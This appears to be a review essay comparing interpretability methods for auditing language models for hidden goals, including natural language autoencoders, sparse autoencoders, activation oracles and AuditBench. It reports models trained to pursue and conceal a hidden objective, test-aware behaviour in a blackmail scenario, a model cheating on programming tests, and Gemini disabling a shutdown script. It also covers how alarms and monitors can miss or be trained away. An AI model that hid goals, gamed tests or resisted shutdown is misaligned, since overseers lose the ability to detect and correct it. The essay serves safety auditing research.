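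The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic but doesn't settle what the references to deception meant.

NLAs have been most clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses to check against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, and read as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

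### Reading suspicion of a test from activations

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for unstated evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one run and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

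To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They marked a transcript as showing test awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this procedure flagged 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Across 16 evaluations, the rate exceeded 5% in ten, and in seven of those the model never said it suspected a test.

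Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The measured rate was generally higher on evaluations. Of 50 internal coding transcripts, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
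- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question in chemistry into a message from someone working in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These results show that the measure responds to some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference could be the artificial feel of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. The steering result is particularly hard to interpret because the researchers added a direction derived from text about testing, then found references to testing in the explanations. This mainly shows that the verbalizer can put such a direction into words when it is present.

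The manipulations also don't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the suspicion and compare the model's behaviour with and without it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The absolute rates mean little, because one reference in 50 explanations is enough to flag a transcript. If each explanation had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. It also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test, and even explanations of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion. An overseer therefore can't treat a lack of references to testing as proof that the model took a scenario to be real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only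 to compare evaluations or conditions.

### Identifying an activation without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to the training criterion. They imagine an explanation that says an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score. Even if the claim does raise the score, it does so by moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. An intervention would be a better test, because a true account of what the activation does should predict what happens when someone changes it.

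Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. When they deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the trend was noisy. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the activation, since a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps to locate the activation. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

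Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations that identify an activation also describe it correctly, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. An explanation scored higher the closer the reconstructor's output was to the true activation. Explanations of the right activation outscored explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in each explanation, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original outscored the altered version only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations), which is compatible with guessing.

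The geometry shows why a false word costs so little. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error is roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

Light paraphrases that kept every claim the same raised the reconstructor's error by 1.78 degrees on average, far more than changes to the facts did.

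This experiment probably makes the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï treats the original explanations as true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another, which would push the result towards 50%.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* provides evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption. Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started an NLA on implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. This NLA ended up explaining 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Two NLAs can therefore explain almost the same amount of variance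 even when the share of plausible claims is about ten times higher in one than in the other.

Lek and colleagues show that the loss can also fail to reward true and useful information. Suppose an explanation fits several possible activations, all of length one, and their average is $\mu$. The lowest average error any reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|.$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. But right and left still average to zero, so the lowest error is 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no credit for it.

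Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to show that the original pointed right. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, while the explanations stayed about as useful. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either.

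Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that NLAs can be wrong about a model's reasoning, and recommend checking NLA explanations by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest when they matter most. Researchers could look for the training data behind the Russian answers, but if a production model had a hidden goal, they might have no independent record to check.

### When longer training makes explanations less useful

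If explanations kept getting more useful as reconstruction improved, developers could simply train NLAs for longer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this works only up to a point. They trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B, using four versions of the method with three random starts each. Every run lasted 500 iterations, with 256 activations per iteration and eight explanations of each. All the tests improved dramatically in the first 100 iterations, but then their results diverged:

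| What a judge had to find out from the explanations | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|
| In which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 someone wrote a book excerpt | Fell |
| How the model might have solved a maths problem it answered without written working | Fell |
| Whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| Which of three age groups a blog's author belonged to | Flat |
| A secret word that the model had been trained to conceal | Rose for most of training |
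| A concept that researchers had added to the activations | Rose for most of training |

The reconstruction reward kept improving while the scores for historical period and maths fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps more in rebuilding the activation replaces information that helps little. The maths problems are only a rough stand-in for auditing, but Bazzani and Mossing count historical period as an auditing test because Qwen3-8B identified the period better from the explanations than from the text itself, under almost every wording of the question. An NLA can therefore become worse at revealing what a model knows but doesn't report while its variance explained goes up.

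The hint test comes closest to measuring what the model uses. The researchers counted a wrong answer as caused by the hint if the model answered correctly without it. Neither longer training nor any of the changes to the method improved the score. Bazzani and Mossing think a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite an experiment in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

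A version of the NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations at once explained about 80% of the variance, and its longest word-for-word quotations from the text averaged about 11 tokens. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any explanation, still explained 64%. A high score may therefore show that an explanation conveys the recent text well, without revealing much about what the model was doing with that text.

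To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. The explanations became vague when they used it throughout training. Using it only for an extra 50 iterations at the end improved accuracy substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA got worse at detecting added concepts. But the judge could only check claims against the text and its likely continuations, so it neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, which an auditor would most like to trust.

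### Training the model to be easier to read

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) proposes changing the model under study instead. An audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B partly motivated the proposal. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and could detect that the reconstruction depended on the claim in only about 2% of cases. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in which the activation was known to contain the information. A probe also had trouble finding specific facts in the activations, so no verbalizer could have reported many of them reliably.

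Dingeto's other evidence came from small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these statements. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little hidden coding in Claude's NLAs, so the problem may depend on the artificial setting.

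The proposed method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the model while it trains. They have to read certain chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to make this possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictors' loss and $w$ sets its weight. In the artificial stories, the codes disappeared and new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time.

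Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model, where the chosen facts were whether certain words were present. With 64 words, newly trained probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The model's loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from no change. But a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

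An overseer could use the probe to check the verbalizer. Dingeto simulated an adversary that edited explanations to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe scored 0.95 at detecting the lies in the model trained with RECAP and 0.51 in the model trained without it, which is close to guessing.

RECAP loses much of reconstruction's appeal because someone has to choose in advance which facts the model should keep readable, so a goal that nobody anticipated would be left out. RECAP also doesn't ensure that the model uses those facts, because the model could store them only for the predictors.

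## The arguments for each aim when looking for misaligned goals

An auditor looking for a misaligned goal, meaning one the developers didn't intend, doesn't know what the goal is or whether the model has one. The reconstruction aim is attractive because the auditor doesn't have to guess, and the use aim because it keeps the search small.

### Listing every feature

The case for reconstruction owes much to a hope among Anthropic's researchers. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wants to be able to claim that a model will never lie to us or manipulate us. Machine learning usually deals in averages, such as the share of inputs from a distribution $D$ on which a model lies:

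$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\text{lies}(x)\right].$$

Olah's claim is much stronger. It requires $\text{lies}(x) = 0$ for every $x$, including inputs unlike any in $D$. Nobody can try every input, so Olah suggests going through the model's features instead. A complete list of them might cover, in some sense, everything the model can do. Olah calls this idea "vague, highly speculative".

Others named it enumerative safety. As *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes it, a model counts as safe if all its features are safe and suit the task, and as unsafe if any feature is harmful or does something nobody understands.

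Claude 3 Sonnet would have failed that test. Templeton and colleagues found that it has latents for biological weapons, for treacherous turns and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. They warn against reading much into this, because the training data of any model trained on human writing includes many stories of betrayal and killer robots. Knowing about lies doesn't mean that a model is able to lie or that it does lie.

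*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more modest version. If a complete list of a model's features contained nothing about biological weapons, the model probably couldn't help anyone make them. This works for knowledge that a model might lack, but it wouldn't work for lying, because any capable language model represents lying. An auditor would have to show that nothing makes the model lie, which requires knowing how the model uses its features as well as which features it has.

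### The argument for explaining everything

An auditor can favour reconstruction without expecting every feature to be harmless. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A misaligned goal leaves some trace in the model's activations.
2. An auditor can't know in advance which parts of the activations will matter in deployment.
3. Whatever an explanation leaves out could contain the trace.
4. Therefore, the auditor should explain everything in the activations.

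A model computes its output from its activations, so a goal must show up somewhere in the activations on any input where it changes the output. It may be absent on other inputs, since the model may compute the goal only after it detects a trigger.

The claim that auditors can't know where to look has better support. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but the model represented whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent.

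In another example, from their own work on Claude 3 Sonnet, they asked the model to forget a word, and it said it had done so, which was impossible. One of the latents active just before the reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas, and they say they might not have thought to look for it. When they set it to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. In a few such case studies, they also built probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find the latents. Steering with the probes usually failed, even where steering with the latents worked.

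It is also true that the remainder could contain the trace, but a better reconstruction score does little to settle whether it does. Suppose the trace has a direction to itself and appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $s$. If the total variance of the activations is $V$, the trace's share of it is

$$w = \frac{p(1-p)\,s^2}{V}.$$

A reconstruction that misses the trace completely leaves at least this share of the variance unexplained, so the score can rule out a complete miss only if the unexplained fraction is below $w$. Even if $s^2$ is as large as $V$, a trace on one token in a million has a share of about one in a million, so the reconstruction would have to explain more than 99.9999% of the variance. The formula fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoders levels off at about 82% with 128 active latents. If the goal is always on, $p = 1$ and $w = 0$, so no score would be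 high enough.

Halving the remainder doesn't halve the chance that it contains the trace, either, because larger dictionaries tend to pick up the rarest features last.

Explaining everything a model represents is also currently impractical. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding the rest with their methods would have taken much more compute than training the model did.

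The auditor would then have to read the results. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million latents that were ever active in their sample. At one minute each, reading them would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. Language models can write the descriptions, and Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of, say, 5%. Checking that many would still take five years. If an automated screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless latents, it would produce 120,000 false leads. If it also caught ten latents that belonged to a goal, they would be about one in 12,000 of those flagged.

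An auditor can shorten the list by checking when latents are active. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and discarded latents that were also active on a question about the weather. Those that remained included latents for ghosts, entrapment and AI escaping human control. Templeton and colleagues point out that the model might use a latent about dangerous AI simply to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. An auditor has to intervene on such a latent to find out what it does.

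### The argument for explaining only what drives behaviour

The use aim starts from that need to intervene:

1. A goal does harm only through the model's behaviour.
2. Interventions can find whatever drives that behaviour.
3. A smaller explanation is easier to check.
4. Therefore, the auditor should explain only what drives the model's behaviour.

It is hard to deny that goals do harm through behaviour, but this includes behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Auditors can safely ignore a structure that can't affect the output on any input, but a lack of effect so far isn't enough reason to ignore one, since it may be dormant.

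The claim about interventions has the same weakness. If the harmful behaviour has never appeared, researchers have no example to trace back to a cause.

Researchers can get around this to some extent by forcing features to be unusually strong. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do. Such tests can reveal behaviour that no prompt has produced, but they don't show that the model is disposed to behave that way without the forcing. Templeton and colleagues make this point about a latent for hatred, which made the model write racist abuse when set to 20 times its maximum.

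Smaller explanations are easier to read. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares the name-completion circuit that researchers found in 2022 with newer ones. The old circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the MLPs. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. However, Gao's team trained the models with these new circuits from scratch to be easy to interpret, so existing models may not have such simple explanations.

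Checking an explanation also means checking that nothing outside it matters. In the earlier bracket example, 14 pieces of a model seemed to be enough, but a set that could withstand an adversary needed 162. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. The use aim therefore saves a lot of work when the question is about a behaviour someone has seen, but much less when the question is whether the model has a hidden goal at all.

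Neither aim helps find a goal that is absent from the activations on every audited input. The reconstruction aim has an advantage when the goal is present but doesn't affect the audited outputs, because tests of use would discard it. The use aim has an advantage when the goal does affect those outputs but accounts for very little variance.

### Alarms and diagnoses

The better aim also depends on whether the auditor wants an alarm, a diagnosis or assurance that there is no misaligned goal. An alarm can rely on a feature that correlates with the goal, even if the model never uses that feature. Sharkey and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both can still help catch the mechanisms. For an alarm, this favours reconstruction, since an explanation limited to what the model uses would leave out some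 good warning signs.

But the correlate has to remain reliable in deployment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail when the inputs change. It attributes the failure to training data that didn't determine which features should carry over to new conditions.

An alarm based on a correlate the model doesn't use is especially fragile if developers train the model against that alarm. The model can lose the correlate without performing any worse, so training could stop the alarm from going off and leave the goal intact.

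Diagnosing and removing a misaligned goal requires knowing what causes the behaviour, which an alarm doesn't necessarily identify. An alarm doesn't provide assurance either. If it doesn't go off, that is only weak evidence that the model has no misaligned goal, unless the goal can't operate without setting it off.

#### A model that registers its mistake too late

Suppose a model gives a false answer to a question, and its activations represent the answer as false only after it starts a new line. A language model computes each activation from the tokens up to that point, so we know without an experiment that this later representation didn't cause the false answer.

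The signal would still make a good alarm, since a probe at the new line could flag the answer before it reached the user. But an investigator who mistook the signal for a cause of the answer might conclude that the model had lied knowingly, and start looking for a motive. Deleting the signal would disable the alarm without correcting the false answer. A complete reconstruction of the activation at the new line would include the signal, but an explanation of what produced the answer should leave it out.

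Real models have a signal like this. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a linear probe on the activation at the line break after an answer. The probe predicted whether the model would later judge the answer wrong and whether the model would change the answer. Models changed 97% of the wrong answers they had judged wrong and 27% of those they had judged correct. So a signal that comes too late to affect the first answer may still affect the second, although prediction alone doesn't prove this.

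A successful probe after the answer also doesn't show that the information was missing beforehand. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes on the first step of a model's reasoning could already distinguish solutions that would turn out wrong. They scored 0.79 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, while a classifier that read only the text scored 0.59. Four attempts to use the signal to correct the reasoning failed, and the paper concludes that the signal isn't a cause. At least one of those attempts is weak evidence about what the signal normally does, because it copied activations from correct solutions into wrong ones and made the output incoherent.

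The early signal may also partly reflect how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions across different questions after controlling for difficulty. They still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

A model can also represent the right answer without using it. In one task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of cases where the model answered incorrectly. Guessing would have been right about 2% of the time.

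An alarm could treat all these cases alike, but the remedies differ. If the model notices its mistake late, developers can give it a chance to revise. If it has the right answer but fails to use it, they need to fix whatever step loses the information. Neither case is evidence of a misaligned goal. To establish one, an investigator would have to show that the model used its knowledge of the truth to choose something false.

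### Usefulness or completeness

Some researchers think the whole field should worry less about completeness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explains why it stopped pursuing a complete account of how models work. The team now judges its research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal.

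The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the researchers thought they had learned little from this measure, because nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let them do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on sparse latents to generalize better to new kinds of data, but the probes mostly didn't.

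Their main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. This raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

Sometimes the team could diagnose a behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro would occasionally disable a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This intervention confirmed the diagnosis, but the approach depended on written reasoning that accurately reflected why the model acted as it did.

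Nanda's team still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody has thought to look for, including hidden goals, but rejects lower reconstruction error as a measure of progress.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, likewise want to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They also argue that developers can't fully establish that a model is aligned without understanding how it makes decisions. These views are compatible because an auditor may need a fairly complete explanation to decide well whether to deploy a model.

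Gao defends the ambitious programme, arguing that outward behaviour may not distinguish an honest model from a scheming one. He compares pragmatic work to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would show at once which assumptions were wrong. He also argues that future systems will probably differ from current ones, so developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

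A commenter who agrees with Gao adds that pragmatic methods tend to find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. If developers understood the cause of the problem, they could correct that instead. The commenter who doubted that anyone could answer even one question perfectly thinks full understanding is unattainable, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit justifies trying.

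Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety work and the ambitious one for guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. That division is reasonable, but no method can yet provide the guarantee. By Gao's own account, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding yet devised. For now, the pragmatists have better evidence on alarms and on diagnosing known behaviour, while the need for assurance that the ambitious programme addresses remains unmet.

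Nanda's team suggests a proxy task directly relevant to misaligned goals. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, then test whether colleagues who haven't been told the goal can find it.

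## Tests on models with known hidden rules or goals

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden goal, and four teams who knew nothing about the goal tried to find it.

### An audit by four teams

The goal concerned reward models, which stand in for human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training. The group trained Haiku on made-up documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this. Haiku also began to exploit the other five, as well as new flaws described in a prompt. It had therefore learned the general goal of doing whatever reward models supposedly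 score highly.

| Team | Access | How the team found the goal | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A latent about flaws in reward models | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Latents, and answers with a forced opening | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Answers with a forced opening, then a keyword search | 10 |
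| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

Team 1 found the hidden goal by examining what the model represents, but it could have done so without looking inside the model. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active latents. One of them was also active on the made-up documents, which revealed the goal. All three successful teams relied on having the training data, in which about one document in 10,000 described the study. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search that data with a small language model unrelated to Haiku, and one of the made-up documents ranked 20th.

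A follow-up by researchers who already knew the answer gives better evidence. They looked at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Of the autoencoder's million latents, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of those concerned flaws in reward models. A text search couldn't have found this, because the token has no content to search. An auditor could find these latents without having seen the model misbehave, which is the main expected benefit of the reconstruction aim.

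Marks and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing latents from the same autoencoder, which is close to changing only the aim and not the method. One ranked latents by how active they were on a prompt. The other steered the model with each latent and ranked them by how much this changed the probability of some odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in a lasagne. Both found the latents about reward models.

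Ranking latents by activity was easier than ranking them by effect. On the sentence Team 1 used, one of these latents ranked sixth at its best token and 37th over the whole prompt. Ranking by effect needed an example of the odd behaviour, and it worked well only with strong steering and when the researchers ignored the direction of the effect. Strengthening a latent about reward-model flaws often made the model less likely to exploit those flaws, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The steering test therefore linked these latents to the behaviour but left their role unclear.

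### The same model without its training data

An outside auditor may not have the documents that gave a model its goal, and a goal that arises in normal training may not come from any particular documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained two auditing tools on general text that didn't include the made-up documents. One was an NLA, which turns activations into text, and the other was a sparse autoencoder. They had an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate a model with the same hidden goal using different sets of tools. An audit succeeded if the auditor's report established that the model knew of the supposed flaws behind its odd habits.

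According to Anthropic, auditors without the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA also helped auditors who could search all the training data succeed more often. It didn't help auditors who could search only the pretraining data, because searching for "reward model" led them almost immediately to the made-up documents in that data. These auditors did better than those with all the data, who mostly searched the later training stages. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition.

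In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's explanations of the activations behind that answer. Some of the explanations described the chocolate as a case of "known reward model biases". The NLA helped auditors work out what the model's odd habits had in common, but it didn't help them find many more of those habits.

Both autoencoders were trained to reconstruct activations from the same layer, so their training objective can't explain why only one helped. The sparse autoencoder had latents for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for flaws in reward models generally. Earlier work on this model found that automated auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder if its training text included the made-up documents. Without those documents, activations on the training text may vary too little along the relevant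 direction for the autoencoder to gain much by learning it.

The NLA's success is also weaker evidence for reconstruction than it seems. The part that writes the explanations started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training brought out this knowledge. That is still useful to an auditor, who can start from a copy of any model whose weights are available, but some of the text may come from the copy's weights instead of the activation it was given.

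The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but never mentioned reward models. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on this model had found the relevant latent there, and auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that clue.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles raise similar doubts about where their answers come from. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own computation, they add an activation $v_i$ from the audited model to the oracle's activation $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

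$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review was positive, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation. This training rewards an oracle for decoding the information needed to answer the question, but doesn't require it to account for the whole activation or to check whether the model uses that information.

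The oracles did well on models that keep secrets. When models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. But the best methods that didn't look inside matched or beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret tested. These tests also can't separate explaining what a model uses from explaining everything it represents, because a model presumably has to use its secret word to give good hints about it.

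Later reports were less favourable. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on a range of safety tasks and found about half of its answers vague. In one experiment, the model worked on problems that either gave all the necessary information or left some out. The researchers chose phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both kinds of problem, such as "That means we only need to". The words were the same but the activations differed, so an oracle that could read the difference should have given different answers. The tested oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases.

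Oracles can often answer by recovering the nearby text from an activation and reasoning about it, which the researchers call text inversion. They can also answer from existing knowledge. When asked about topics that Qwen censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than an oracle given activations.

*Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that an oracle trained from a model that already behaves badly is unreliable at detecting the same behaviour in other models. This problem matters more for audits because auditors could run into it when they have only the suspect model to start from. It might also affect NLAs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training questions so that recovering the text was less useful, which made the answers somewhat less vague and less often invented.

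If auditors have the original version of a fine-tuned model, they can avoid some of these problems by describing only what changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran both versions on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the result to an NLA trained on the original. The text named the secret word for most of the models that had one. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need to ask the right question. But for models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the NLA did worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

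### AuditBench

Tests on a few models can make a tool look better or worse than it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

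With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools didn't look inside the model. Each used another language model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |

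Tools that examined a model's internals helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing it. On those models, the tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the auditor did 3 to 4 percentage points worse using the tools than using conversation alone.

Whether a tool reads activations or changes them doesn't explain how well it worked. The two best tools were activation oracles, which read activations, and steering based on answers that elicited confessions, which changes activations. Sparse autoencoders also read activations but gave little benefit on average. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, which misled the auditor.

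Some tools produced the right information, but the auditor failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, an auditor's low success rate with a tool doesn't show that the tool missed the information.

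Sparse autoencoders were more useful on a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. They raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though activation oracles reached 14 and two of the prompting tools reached 15.

Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated other users normally. None of the tools that examined the model's internals helped. The activation-based tools used activations from 50 general prompts, and the model may have computed nothing about this favouritism until a user mentioned Anthropic. If so, even a perfect reconstruction of those activations would have missed it. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs.

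### Planted decision rules

AuditBench's best tools worked by getting models to reveal their behaviour. When that is possible, a tool that examines a model's internals can seem useful even if better questions would have found the same things. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore controlled what each model revealed about itself.

One experiment used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The scenarios were buying a car, choosing a film and violating a safety policy. Every input listed ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain a false one that used entirely different fields, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves.

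The auditor saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs and one tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 used this to guess the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 other inputs. Only the tool's output varied.

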